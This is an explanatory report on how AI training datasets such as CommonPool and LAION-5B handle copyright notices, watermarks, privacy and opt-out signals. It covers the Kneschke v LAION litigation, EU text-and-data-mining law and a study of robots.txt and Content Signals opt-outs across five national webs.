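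CommonPool's predecessor, LAION-5B, came from the same source. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, also took image addresses and alt text from WAT files, downloaded the pictures and released only links. They used CLIP to discard pairs whose text did not fit the picture, which cut about 50 billion pairs to 5.85 billion. CommonPool's makers left this filtering to the user. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, was trained on parts of LAION-5B. A photographer later sued LAION, the German nonprofit that produced the dataset. No list exists of commercial models trained on CommonPool, but it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B.

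### The ferry photograph without its page

CommonPool stops in 2022, but a dataset made in the same way from the November 2026 crawl would reduce Dai Prosser's photograph in the invented *Skerry Post* to something like this:

```
url              https://img.example/ferry.jpg
text             The ferry leaving harbour at dawn
original_width   1600
original_height  1067
sha256           (a 64-character checksum)
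face_bboxes      (none)
```

The dataset entry no longer identifies the newspaper, the article or the photographer. A user looking for the terms of use has only the domain img.example, which might belong to a storage company that serves pictures for thousands of sites. That company's terms would cover its own service, not Prosser's rights. The newspaper's robots.txt file doesn't cover img.example, because such a file applies only to the host that publishes it.

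Prosser's name is in the copyright field inside the image file, where none of the text extractors would find it. CommonPool's download tool saves a picture's Exif fields, so it can still recover the copyright notice if the server sends the file with its metadata intact.

The WAT files group image links by page, so the software had the page address when it made each pair. Keeping the address would have needed some care, because if two newspapers load Prosser's photograph from the same image address and give it the same alt text, deduplication leaves a single record. That record would need both page addresses. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* recommends that future datasets include the page address. A user could then look for a credit or licence on the page, but would still have to check what the licence covers. The licence in the *Skerry Post* footer, for example, applies only to the text.

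### Copyright notices

*How Do Data Owners Say No?*, published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in March 2026, measured how often CommonPool's images come with a claim of ownership. The researchers took two random subsets, of 12.8 million and 128 million image-caption pairs, and kept the pairs with English captions. About a quarter of those images were no longer available, which left 4.8 million and 47.7 million.

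The team looked for copyright notices in three places. It searched the captions for the © sign, "copr." and similar wording. It ran OCR software on the pictures and searched the resulting text in the same way. It also counted every picture whose Exif copyright field was not empty. The table shows the results for the larger subset.

| Where the notice was | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | 98,555 | 0.21% |
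| Text visible in the picture | 38,697 | 0.08% |
| Exif copyright field | 1.09 million | 2.28% |
| At least one of these | 1.22 million | 2.55% |

This subset is a hundredth of CommonPool, so the full set should have about 122 million English-captioned pictures with a notice. The smaller subset gave almost the same percentages, which makes the estimate more credible.

Of the 123,096 pictures in the smaller subset that had a notice, at most 747 had one in more than one of the three places. A developer who searched only the captions, which doesn't require downloading the pictures, would find fewer than one in ten of these notices.

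The figure of 122 million is about 1% of CommonPool, but the other 99% is not necessarily free to use, because copyright does not depend on a notice and many sites remove metadata from the pictures they publish. IPTC, the technical standards body of the news industry, regularly checks for this, and its *About Metawatch* reports that in September 2026, 89.3% of the pictures it sampled from news sites had no embedded metadata and only 7.7% had a credit or copyright line. Other sites are unlikely to keep photographers' names much more often than news publishers do.

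A notice such as "© Dai Prosser" identifies the owner, but it doesn't show whether Prosser would object to a model being trained on the picture. The search patterns also included the names of Creative Commons licences, so some of the captions counted as having a notice give permission.

Image files can also record a refusal of AI training in a field separate from the copyright notice. IPTC's *Generative AI Opt-Out Best Practice Recommendations* (2025) describes this field, called Data Mining, with values such as "Prohibited for Generative AI/ML training", and advises owners to fill in both. The audit did not check for the Data Mining field. IPTC also suggests writing a refusal into the copyright notice, so some of the 1.09 million Exif fields may contain one, but the audit counted those fields and did not report their contents.

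### Watermarks

A watermark is harder to lose than metadata because it is part of the picture. The team checked 955 random CommonPool images by eye and found watermarks on 106 (11.1%). Allowing for sampling error, the true share is probably between 9% and 13%, which would be more than a billion images in the full dataset.

A developer who wanted to leave these images out would need software to find them. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* tested four detectors on a standard collection of watermarked and clean pictures, then on the 955 web images. The scores are F1 scores out of 100.

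| Detector | Standard test | CommonPool images |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, trained on watermarks | 96.7 | 46.8 |
| Gemma 3, a general vision-language model | 89.7 | 52.7 |
| MobileViTv2, trained on watermarks | 88.5 | 19.2 |
| RolmOCR | 66.3 | 54.8 |

Half of the standard pictures have watermarks, compared with one in nine of the web images. False alarms therefore lower the score more on the web images, which explains some of the drop. But if YOLOv8 had made errors at the same rates in both tests, its score would have fallen only to about 89. It found barely half of the watermarks on web images, and more than half of its detections there were wrong. The detectors tended to mistake any text in a picture for a watermark, and web images often contain signs, slogans and product names.

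LAION-5B includes a watermark score for every image, which can be used to filter out watermarked ones. The team checked 1,308 of its images and found watermarks on 176. At the usual cut-off, the scores identified about half of those 176, and only about a third of the images they flagged had a watermark.

A watermark with a stock agency's name across the middle of a picture usually means that the picture is for sale. But the definition the team gave the two vision-language models also included a brand name or web link in a corner, which may be there to attract visitors. As with copyright notices, the 11% measures how often pictures are marked, which doesn't show how often owners object to training.

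### The image hosts' terms

For the audit, two people also classified the terms of service of the 50 domains with the most images. Of the images from these domains, 57.1% came from sites that prohibit scraping in general, and another 3.2% from sites that prohibit both scraping and AI use. The paper's summary gives the total as 60%. About a third came from sites that limit use to personal, research or non-commercial purposes.

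The 50 domains hold only about 45% of the English-captioned pictures, so the 60% is roughly a quarter of all the pictures examined. Nobody classified the terms of the many smaller hosts, so the share that forbid scraping could be higher or lower there.

A more basic difficulty is that, without the page address, it can be hard to tell whose terms apply to a picture. Companies that deliver files for other people's websites served 27.1% of the pictures on the 50 domains, and website-hosting services served another 18.6%. A picture at an amazonaws.com address may belong to a shop, a museum or a newspaper, each with its own terms, and a reader cannot tell which from Amazon's terms. For 46.9% of the pictures, the host's terms specified no licence.

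Even clear terms may not reflect the owner's wishes. Pinterest serves pictures that its users collected from other sites, so its rules on scraping are its own, not the photographers'. A site may forbid scraping a picture that its photographer would gladly share, or have no rule against scraping one whose photographer objects. Still, given the 60% figure, a developer who downloads CommonPool will often break a host's stated rules. Whether those rules bind someone who never agreed to them is a separate legal question.

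### Refusals that come after the crawl

Suppose that the *Skerry Post* starts refusing CCBot in 2027. Common Crawl will stop fetching its pages, but a dataset already made from the November 2026 crawl will not change. Each new user's software will still request the ferry photograph from img.example, even years after the newspaper withdrew its consent.

CommonPool has this problem on a large scale, because its pages date from before most sites had any rules about AI. Hong, Hutson and colleagues note in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) that large numbers of sites began to restrict AI crawlers only in 2023. By the time of their study, people had downloaded the index files for the DataComp datasets, including smaller subsets, 2.2 million times. This figure does not show how many people then downloaded the images.

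In the smaller English subset, *How Do Data Owners Say No?* found 313,920 pictures, about 15% of the pictures on the 50 largest domains, on hosts whose robots.txt files now block CCBot completely. The paper suggests that these hosts withdrew their consent after the crawl. Many of them probably did, but the figure does not prove it. Common Crawl gets an image's address from the page that displays it and need not visit the image's host, so a host could have blocked CCBot from the start and still have its pictures in CommonPool.

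The hosts' refusals would have done little even if they had come in time, because they mostly name well-known crawlers such as CCBot and OpenAI's GPTBot, and people download CommonPool with other software. According to IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, 12.6% of the news sites it checked refuse img2dataset, CommonPool's download tool, by name. But Hong and colleagues found that the tool did not consult robots.txt, so in 2025 even those refusals had no effect on it.

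The tool does obey the X-Robots-Tag, a line that a server can send with an image. As MDN's *X-Robots-Tag header* points out, a crawler has to request the file before it can read the line, so the site still has to handle the request. The site must also send the line with every image. Very few sites use it to refuse AI training. IPTC's *noai / noimageai meta robots* lists only 1 of 502 news publishers with an AI-specific refusal in this header or in the equivalent tag on its pages.

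A server can refuse to send the file, which works whether or not the software cooperates. When Hong and colleagues tried to download the images for a random 12.8 million CommonPool records in April 2025, 21.4% failed to download. Dead links were the most common cause, accounting for 35.4% of the failures. In another 19.0%, about half a million cases, the server replied that access was forbidden. Some of those images opened normally in a browser, so the servers had probably recognised the download tool and blocked it. Hong and colleagues regard this as an explicit refusal of consent. It may be one in many cases, but servers also block automated requests to save bandwidth.

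Specsserver.com accounts for 0.4% of CommonPool, but none of its pictures would download, and its front page is now a login screen. Either the owner closed the site after the dataset came out, or the pictures were never meant for the public. In the first case, earlier users of the dataset have copies that later users cannot get.

Releasing links instead of images has one advantage for owners. If Prosser has img.example delete the photograph, nobody can download it from that address, whereas a dataset that stored the picture would keep distributing it. But the caption and the dead link remain in the index, and anyone who already downloaded the photograph keeps their copy. Prosser would also have to find every other copy on the web. *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping*, by Spawning, a company that runs a registry of refusals, explains that an opt-out applies to one image address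 on one server. CommonPool treats the same picture at two addresses as two records.

### People in the pictures

A photographer can license a picture even if the people in it never agreed to its publication or its use in training. Hong and colleagues searched the same 12.8 million records for personal information. They used software to flag possible cases, then checked the flagged pictures by hand because the software made many mistakes. Three members of their team also worked on the consent audit, so the two studies are not fully independent.

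They found credit cards with their security codes, passports, driving licences and US social security numbers. They also found a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and medical condition. Such pictures often came from news articles or blogs. The parents may well have agreed to the article, but that would not be consent to the picture's use in an image dataset.

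Hong and colleagues estimate that CommonPool contains between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés and cover letters from real people. They searched a thousandth of the dataset by keyword and found 3,634 pictures, of which 805 were readable résumés or cover letters that did not look fake. They matched 168 of these to real people, mostly through LinkedIn, and required at least three details to agree. Their estimate is probably low, because the search missed some résumés and some applicants have no public profile.

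Many of the résumés in CommonPool include a home address or a date of birth, and a few mention a disability or a criminal record. Some also list the phone numbers of referees or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Job seekers who post a résumé online want strangers to read it, but the referees and children had no part in the decision to post it.

To protect people, CommonPool's makers ran a face detector on every picture, and the download tool blurs the faces it found unless the user turns this off. In their test on 3,293 pictures, the detector caught 90.5% of those with visible faces. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 pictures and checked those where only Rekognition had found a face. They confirmed that 854 of these showed real people, which implies that at least 100 million pictures in CommonPool have unblurred faces. Most of these faces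 are under 400 square pixels and would be hard to recognise, but some are clear. The index also gives the position of every face that the first detector found, which would help anyone who wanted to collect faces.

The Exif fields that may preserve Prosser's name can also reveal where people live. About 102,000 of the downloaded pictures had location data, and Hong and colleagues found exact coordinates in 28.6% of the 5,000 they examined. About 6% of the pictures with exact coordinates also had somebody's full name. Deleting all the metadata would protect these people, but it would also delete most of the copyright notices that the consent audit found. To keep those notices, a developer would have to remove the location but leave the copyright field, which may also contain the name of a private person who did not know it was there.

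Whether the law protects people whose details are already public depends on where they live and who uses the data. Hong and colleagues explain that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers personal data even when anyone can view it online. California's privacy law exempts much of what people have made public themselves, but not data exposed in other ways, such as a leaked database. The California law also applies mainly to larger businesses, so it is more likely to apply to a company that trains a model on CommonPool than to the researchers who compiled the list.

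In practice, people have to find their own data and ask for its removal. Hugging Face, which distributes CommonPool, offers a search tool from Spawning for this purpose, but few people would think to look for themselves in a list of 12.8 billion links. Someone who found their medical records in LAION-5B asked for help. One of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, since LAION's team "are not hosting any of these images".

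## Kneschke v LAION: a photographer's objection to an image dataset

The German stock photographer Robert Kneschke found many of his pictures in one of LAION's datasets and asked the association to remove them. LAION replied in 2023 that it "only maintains a database containing links" to public images, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). Kneschke took LAION to court. LAION had to download the pictures to make the database, and the case is about one of those downloads. Two Hamburg courts have ruled for LAION, and the case is now before the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

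### The photograph and the agency's terms

Kneschke offered paid licences for the photograph through a stock agency, Bigstock. The agency showed a watermarked preview on its public website and kept its terms of use on a separate page. By January 2021, the terms forbade visitors to use "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site for any purpose, with downloading, scraping and caching given as examples. The regional court's judgment, LG Hamburg (2024), sets out the wording.

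LAION held its founding meeting in July 2021 and made LAION-5B later that year. LAION downloaded each picture to check whether it matched its caption. Kneschke's photograph passed, and LAION added the photograph's web address and caption to the dataset. LAION says its software then deleted the files immediately. Kneschke disputes this, at least for his own picture.

Kneschke's lawsuit dates from 27 April 2023, according to Hahn's *Stock photographer sues AI association LAION*. He asked the court to bar LAION from copying the photograph for AI training datasets again, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. He did not ask for a ruling on any model trained with the dataset.

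LAION first questioned whether Kneschke had taken the picture. The regional court settled this by examining the raw image data on his laptop, which was better evidence of authorship than anything in the dataset. The agency's watermark did not weaken his claim, because the court treated the watermarked preview as an altered version of his photograph. Anyone who copied it still needed his consent or a legal exception.

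### The exceptions and the right to opt out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations copy works to which they have lawful access and mine them for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, copy such works for mining unless the owner has reserved the right.

Germany put these rules into sections 60d and 44b of its Copyright Act. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) translates the main parts of both, along with the Federal Court's summary of the dispute. Section 44b defines text and data mining as the automated analysis of one or more digital works to obtain information, such as patterns, trends and correlations.

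The German rule on reservations is stricter than the directive's. Article 4(3) requires owners to reserve the right expressly and in an appropriate manner, and gives machine-readable means as an example for works online. Under Section 44b, a reservation for an online work has no effect unless it is machine-readable. Neither text defines "machine-readable". One of the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, lists a website's terms and conditions among machine-readable means. That helps Kneschke, although the recital may mean only terms that software can process.

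*Long-awaited German judgment by the District Court of Hamburg (Kneschke v. LAION)*, by Hembt, Lutzhöft and Bond, connects the case with Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a copyright policy. The policy must include identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, including through state-of-the-art technology. This duty did not exist when LAION made its dataset, and it applies to companies that put models on the market, not to someone who only publishes a list of links.

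A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet the duty. Those that sign its copyright chapter promise to obey robots.txt and not to circumvent paywalls. They also promise to respect other machine-readable protocols that standards bodies have adopted or that owners widely use. In December 2025, the European Commission began consulting on a list of accepted protocols. The list is still unfinished, so robots.txt is the only protocol that signatories can be sure they have to obey.

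### The two sides' arguments

LAION accepted that its download was a copy in the legal sense. It needed only one exception to apply, whereas Kneschke had to defeat all of them. His argument had six steps:

1. LAION copied the photograph without his permission. He had offered it for paid licences, so showing a preview online did not amount to consent.
2. The exception for temporary copies does not apply, because downloading a photograph separately is not a passing technical step.
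3. The general mining exception does not apply, because it is for finding information hidden in data. AI training uses the creative content itself and leads to products that compete with the originals.
4. Even if the general exception did cover such copying, the agency had reserved the right on his behalf, in words that software could recognise.
5. The research exception does not apply, because LAION supplies data to others and works closely with companies.
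6. LAION therefore infringed his copyright.

LAION replied that people who put pictures on the open web consent to the usual uses of them, and that its use was one of these. It also called the copy temporary because its software had deleted the file. Finally, LAION argued that lawmakers had AI training in mind when they wrote the general mining exception.

LAION objected that the agency had made the reservation, not Kneschke, who had written in an email that he had neither the expertise nor the money to make one himself. LAION also argued that the wording was too general, since it mentioned neither data mining nor copying, and that the terms could not have been written with the German mining rule in mind because they were older than the rule. Its final objection was that the terms were in ordinary language. In LAION's view, a machine-readable reservation needs a code that software can process,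 or at least keywords such as "data mining".

Two of these objections are weak. Downloading and caching are both forms of copying, and the terms forbade both. The age of the terms should not matter much either, because they were still on the agency's site when LAION downloaded the picture. The objection about ordinary language is much stronger, and it decided the dispute over the general exception.

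On the question of research, LAION described itself as a nonprofit association of volunteers that trains its own models and publishes its methods. Other researchers had cited its paper on the dataset 1,403 times by April 2024. Kneschke pointed to a chat message from September 2021. He said it showed a co-founder urging the team to hurry because someone at an AI company had arranged $5,000 in funding and was to get the data even if the public had to wait. LAION acknowledged that another company had supplied computing power while the association was starting up, but denied receiving money from that company or giving it preferential access or control.

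### How the two Hamburg courts ruled

The regional court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024, and the higher regional court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. The two courts differed on the general mining exception, as the table shows.

| Question | Regional court | Higher regional court |
|---|---|---|
| Did LAION make a copy? | yes | yes |
| Does the research exception apply? | yes | yes |
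| Does the general mining exception apply? | doubtful, left open | yes |
| Can the agency reserve the right? | yes, in a side remark | yes |
| Were the agency's terms machine-readable? | left open, though ordinary language might be enough | not shown for 2021 |

The regional court held that the exception for temporary copies did not apply. LAION had deliberately downloaded the pictures before analysing them, and they disappeared only because LAION had programmed its software to delete them. It had not told the court how long it kept them.

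Both courts accepted that the research exception applied. A Dutch case note, *Kneschke/LAION* (2025), explains that the regional court treated LAION as a non-profit research organisation that had downloaded the photograph to verify the data in its dataset. According to the higher court's press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), making the dataset was itself applied research because LAION worked methodically, others could check the work, and the aim was to gain knowledge later.

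The higher court saw no obstacle in companies also being able to use the dataset. German law excludes a research organisation if a company has both a decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. The court found no such influence, so early access for a donor would not have been enough to exclude LAION, even if Kneschke could have proved it.

This broad view of research has a large effect on consent signals, because owners cannot opt out of the research exception. LAION could have relied on that exception even if Bigstock had refused every crawler in its robots.txt file. A company that downloads the pictures on LAION's list makes its own copies. Unless it qualifies as a research organisation, it needs the general exception, which does not apply when the owner has validly reserved their rights. A nonprofit can therefore lawfully compile a list that a company may not lawfully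 be able to use in full. Because the list has no field for reservations, the company has to work out for itself which pictures are off limits.

The higher court's reasoning on the general exception was narrow. LAION's software had compared a picture with its caption to see whether they matched. The court considered this mining because it produced information, so it did not have to decide whether training a model is mining too. Kneschke's main complaint, that training produces competitors to his work, had little bearing on a copy that LAION made to check a caption. The court also found that this copying did not unduly harm his interests.

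That approach follows from what Kneschke asked the court to forbid. But it also treats building the dataset and training models on it as separate stages, so the nonprofit that built the dataset does not have to answer for how companies use it.

The two courts took similar views of the agency's role. The regional court thought a licensee could make a valid reservation. The higher court attributed the agency's reservation to Kneschke because he had used the agency to market his pictures. Otherwise, most stock photographers would have no practical way to object, because they cannot edit an agency's terms or its robots.txt file. Kneschke had chosen his agency, but it is less clear whether a platform's default setting should count as its users' decision.

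### Whether software can read ordinary terms of use

The regional court took "machine-readable" to mean "machine-understandable", the law firm Dentons reports. On that view, whether a refusal is machine-readable depends on what software could understand at the time of copying. The court also saw a contradiction in letting AI developers use the mining exception to build models that understand text while excusing them from using such models to read an owner's refusal.

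The higher court accepted that the date mattered, but put the burden of proof on Kneschke. He had to show that software could have read the agency's terms in the second half of 2021, before ChatGPT came out. He named a tool, WebOpt-Out, and said that another service had recognised the reservation, but this did not persuade the court. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* adds that the reservation was in the website's source code as well as its terms, so a crawler could load it as text, but that was not enough.

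Open Future's *LAION Round 2* compares the Hamburg ruling with two others, neither of them about AI training. In October 2025, the Danish Maritime and Commercial Court held that a ban on scraping in a publicly accessible web policy could be a valid reservation, so the reservation in Kneschke might have been enough in Denmark. The Amsterdam District Court had been stricter in late 2024. It did not require a particular technical standard, but it did require that automated systems be able to detect and process the reservation in practice.

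Almost any language model could now detect that Bigstock's terms forbid scraping. If that makes the terms machine-readable, so is nearly every refusal that a person can read, including one on a scanned page, and the condition in section 44b excludes hardly anything. This is a problem for Kneschke's side, since lawmakers presumably meant the condition to exclude something. The problem for LAION's side is that if only coded signals count, a developer is free to ignore a refusal that its software can interpret.

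Cost is no longer a good reason to ignore an objection written in a site's terms. At the speed of MinerU-HTML's small model, one A100 could process a page of terms from every host in the November 2026 Common Crawl release in about five months. A model a hundred times slower would need about two weeks on a thousand A100s, which is a lot of computing for a small nonprofit but not for a company that trains large models.

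Finding the right terms is harder. LAION's software had the address of a picture and did not need to open the agency's terms, which were on another page. Many pictures, like Dai Prosser's ferry photograph, also come from a different server than the page that shows them, so software that requested only the picture would not load a refusal in the *Skerry Post*'s footer. Even if it did, it would have to work out whether a phrase such as "our pictures" included one that belongs to Prosser.

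The terms can also be difficult to interpret. Some sites forbid bots but welcome search engines, or allow research without defining it. A language model will misread some of these terms, and two developers using different models may interpret the same sentence differently. A fixed code avoids most such disputes, which is a better argument for requiring one than the claim that software cannot understand English or German.

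The Amsterdam court's test seems the most workable of these because it depends on what an automated system can do in practice. A clause on a separate page would have been a poor reservation in 2021 and would be a better one today under this test. It would still be safer for an owner to add a coded signal.

If the date of copying decides whether a reservation counts, developers need to record that date. The same reservation could have no effect on a copy made in 2021 but forbid one made in 2026. Anyone who downloads pictures from LAION's list today makes new copies, even though the list is five years old. The date of copying can easily be lost, as it was for the PDFs that Hugging Face downloaded a second time for FinePDFs.

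### The Federal Court and Like Company v Google

The Federal Court heard the case on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, a report from the news agency AFP, presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that the download was a copy, which left the question of whether an exception justified it. He also stressed that the case concerned only the making of the dataset, whether or not anyone later used it for training.

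Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means analysing large amounts of data, and that LAION had compared only one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining. The German definition favours LAION, since it covers the analysis of "one or more" works. But the definition implements an EU directive, and Koch explained that the court must refer any open question about the directive to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A few days later, Preiss reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) that a referral looked likely.

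The EU's Court of Justice already has a case on generative AI, Like Company v Google (C-250/25). Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news sites, accuses Google of training Gemini models on the publisher's articles and reproducing those articles in the chatbot's answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave an opinion on 3 November 2026.

dasTECHNO's *EuGH-Generalanwalt* (2026) summarises it. Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the Hungarian court's two questions about training. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and in Szpunar's view training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' right covers. He added that the general mining exception in Article 4 usually covers the use of protected works to train a language model. On the chatbot's answers he was less favourable to Google.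 They may infringe the publisher's right if they repeat an article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original.

The opinion does not bind the judges, and they have not set a date for their ruling. If they share Szpunar's view of training, Kneschke's argument that AI training is not mining will fail throughout the EU. Article 4 would then be the main permission for commercial training, and reservations would matter more because they would be the owner's main way to withhold that permission. Szpunar did not settle what form a reservation must take.

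Kneschke could find his photographs because LAION published its list. In the Hungarian case, Like Company lacked evidence that its articles were in Google's training data, and it would have needed a similar list from Google to show that they were. Developers that keep their sources secret are harder to sue, which gives other developers a reason not to publish theirs.

The Federal Court did not set a date for its decision at the September hearing. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), published on 23 November, gives the date as 17 December 2026. The court could decide the case that day or first refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, which would delay a final judgment until those questions were answered.

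## Opt-outs from AI training on five national webs

Part of Robert Kneschke's case against LAION depended on whether his agency's refusal was machine-readable. Websites can refuse AI training in several machine-readable ways, and Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, looked for them on 3.4 million sites in Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. The share of sites that opted out ranged from 0.70% to 3.82%, depending on the country. In Czechia and Slovakia, most opt-outs came from a single setting in one company's online-shop software.

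### Three ways to refuse

The invented *Skerry Post* could refuse a real crawler by name in its robots.txt file. These lines address GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

A robots.txt rule cannot specify how pages may be used. OpenAI has separate crawlers for training, for search and for fetching pages that users ask about, so a newspaper can block one and allow the others. It can't separate uses this way with Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, because researchers, archivists and AI developers all use the same copies. The newspaper also has to know a crawler's name to block it individually. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) points out that the only way to block an unknown crawler is to block all crawlers, including those of search engines, unless the file makes exceptions.

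Content Signals describe uses instead. Cloudflare (2025), a company that delivers and protects other people's websites, introduced them in September 2025 as an addition to robots.txt:

```
User-Agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

The asterisk applies the rules to every crawler, including those the owner has never heard of. The second line permits search indexing and refuses training. A third signal, `ai-input`, covers feeding a page into a model to answer someone's question. The example leaves it out, so the site neither permits nor refuses that use.

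None of the three signals can set a condition such as payment or credit to the author. Cloudflare's *robots.txt setting* describes a fourth field, still being tested, for what a crawler may keep. The field's middle value, `use=reference`, allows indexing, excerpts and a link back. Content Signals also depend on crawlers recognising them. An older crawler would skip the second line and find only `Allow: /`, which permits it to fetch everything.

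The TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, comes from a community group at W3C, the main standards body for the web. It is designed for text and data mining, the activity that the EU's copyright exceptions cover. A site publishes a file named tdmrep.json in a directory called `.well-known`, as W3C's *Technique based on a well known file hosted on the origin server* explains. The newspaper's file might contain this entry:

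```json
[{
  "location": "/",
  "tdm-reservation": 1,
  "tdm-policy": "https://skerrypost.example/tdm-policy.json"
}]
```

The number 1 reserves the mining rights for every page on the site, and the last line points to the terms for getting permission. If that line is missing, software should assume that permission is unavailable, according to W3C's *Minutes, September 7th, 2021* (2021). TDMRep can therefore lead a developer to a licence, which the other two forms cannot. But the reservation applies to mining in general, so the entry alone cannot refuse AI training while allowing other kinds of analysis.

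### Copies without their refusals

The robots.txt and tdmrep.json files are on the publisher's server, separate from the articles. If another site copies Ruth Okell's ferry article, a crawler that finds the copy will check the other site's files, which may permit everything. Common Crawl's page records contain neither file. A site can also put a TDMRep reservation in the page's HTML or in the headers its server sends, and the WARC record would then include it. But the extractor would drop the reservation because it is not part of the visible article, so Okell's text would reach a training corpus without any record of a refusal.

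A refusal also has no effect on existing copies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, sampled pages from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational text from Common Crawl. Over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, refused Common Crawl access to those pages. FineWeb-Edu keeps each page's address and crawl date, so a developer could check a site's current robots.txt before training on its pages.

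### How refusals spread from 2023

Site owners had little reason to refuse AI crawlers before ChatGPT came out, and few did. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, traced what happened next, using the Internet Archive's copies of robots.txt files and terms of service from 14,000 domains in three training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The sample combined the roughly 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to each corpus with 10,000 domains chosen at random.

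A domain counted as restricted if its robots.txt disallowed its entire site to at least one crawler run by an AI developer or web archive. Such domains accounted for less than 3% of the tokens from the largest sources in April 2023 and 20–33% a year later, depending on the corpus. Most of the rise came after mid-2023, when OpenAI and Google announced crawler names that sites could disallow. Across the complete corpora, the share rose from about 1% to 5–7%.

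Large sources opted out much more often than ordinary ones. Of the top 2,000 domains, 26.5% had a restrictive robots.txt file, compared with 3.4% of the random sample. News sites changed most. Among the largest sources, the restricted share of news tokens rose from 3% to nearly 45% in a year.

Many of these refusals were incomplete or contradictory. Sites that refused OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the tokens from C4's largest sources, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic and 4.1% for Meta. Longpre and colleagues think that many administrators did not know about the smaller developers or could not keep their lists up to date. About 4.5% of sites refused "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic told the researchers it did not use, but not ClaudeBot, its actual crawler. About 35% of the tokens from C4's largest sources came from sites whose terms forbade crawling but whose robots.txt files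 set no restriction on AI crawlers.

By September 2025, a quarter of the thousand most visited websites in the world and 10.6% of the top million refused GPTBot, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. The top million leaves out most of the web, including nearly all the small shops, clubs and local firms that make up a national domain such as .cz.

### The five-country study

In October 2026, Lawenda crawled every domain that Common Crawl had recorded in the five countries' zones between July and September. The Polish list also included domains from older crawls and from links. In total, 3,445,751 sites responded. Only about 1% of the sites in each zone were on a standard list of popular websites.

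A site counted as opting out if its robots.txt refused a known generative AI crawler access to the whole site or contained `ai-train=no`. TDMRep reservations, "noai" tags on the home page and plain-language statements in certain files also counted. A refusal addressed to all crawlers did not count, because it doesn't mention AI. Including those refusals would raise the range of opt-out rates from 0.70–3.82% to 1.19–4.03%.

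Over 93% of the opt-outs in every country were crawler refusals or Content Signals. TDMRep was the main form in at most 1.73%, although it was the only one of these designed for the EU rule. Refusals in terms of service, the kind Kneschke relied on, were also rare. Lawenda searched the terms pages of a separate sample for wording about AI training or data mining, and estimated that between 0.005% and 0.092% of all sites had such a refusal, depending on the country. The search did not look for broader terms like those of Kneschke's agency, which mentioned only bots and scraping. Longpre and colleagues counted any ban on crawling and found that terms of service restricted 45% of C4's tokens.

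Many sites that refused particular crawlers did not refuse CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, so any developer could still get their pages through Common Crawl. The share that also refused CCBot ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland.

### Who set each signal

The software behind a shop or website, rather than its owner, usually writes the robots.txt file, so Lawenda compared the files to find out where each opt-out came from.

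A file that matched a company's template counted as a vendor default if the opt-out was included unless the site owner removed it, and as a vendor option if the owner had to switch it on. Three companies included the opt-out by default: Shoptet, a Czech platform for online shops; IdoSell, a Polish one; and PixelX, a German web host. Vendor options came from companies such as Cloudflare and the website builder Squarespace. Some files matched no template but were byte-for-byte identical to a file on another site. Lawenda classed these as shared files, which probably came from a plugin or a copied list. The remaining files were classed as individual.

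Lawenda used help pages, archived files and, in Shoptet's case, a trial shop to tell default settings from optional ones. Common Crawl had copies of the robots.txt files of 25 sampled Shoptet shops from both August and September 2026. For 23 of the shops, the line `search=yes, ai-train=no` appeared only in the second copy. Shoptet probably added it in a single update, since so many merchants are unlikely to have made the same change within a few weeks. When Lawenda opened the trial shop in November, its settings page was already set to refuse AI training.

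| Country | Sites that opt out | Opt-outs from vendor defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 3.82% | 78% |
| Slovakia | 2.94% | 71% |
| Poland | 2.08% | 15–20% |
| Hungary | about 1.0% | 15–20% |
| Germany | 0.70% | 15–20% |

The Hungarian rate was calculated from the study's regression results. The Polish rate is high partly because of the extra domains on Poland's list. Among the Polish domains that came from the same crawls as the other countries' lists, the rate was 1.32%.

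Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84% and the Slovak rate to 0.88%, close to Germany's. Czech law requires a reservation to be machine-readable, while Slovak law doesn't specify a form. The two countries' similar rates probably have more to do with their shared shop software than with either law.

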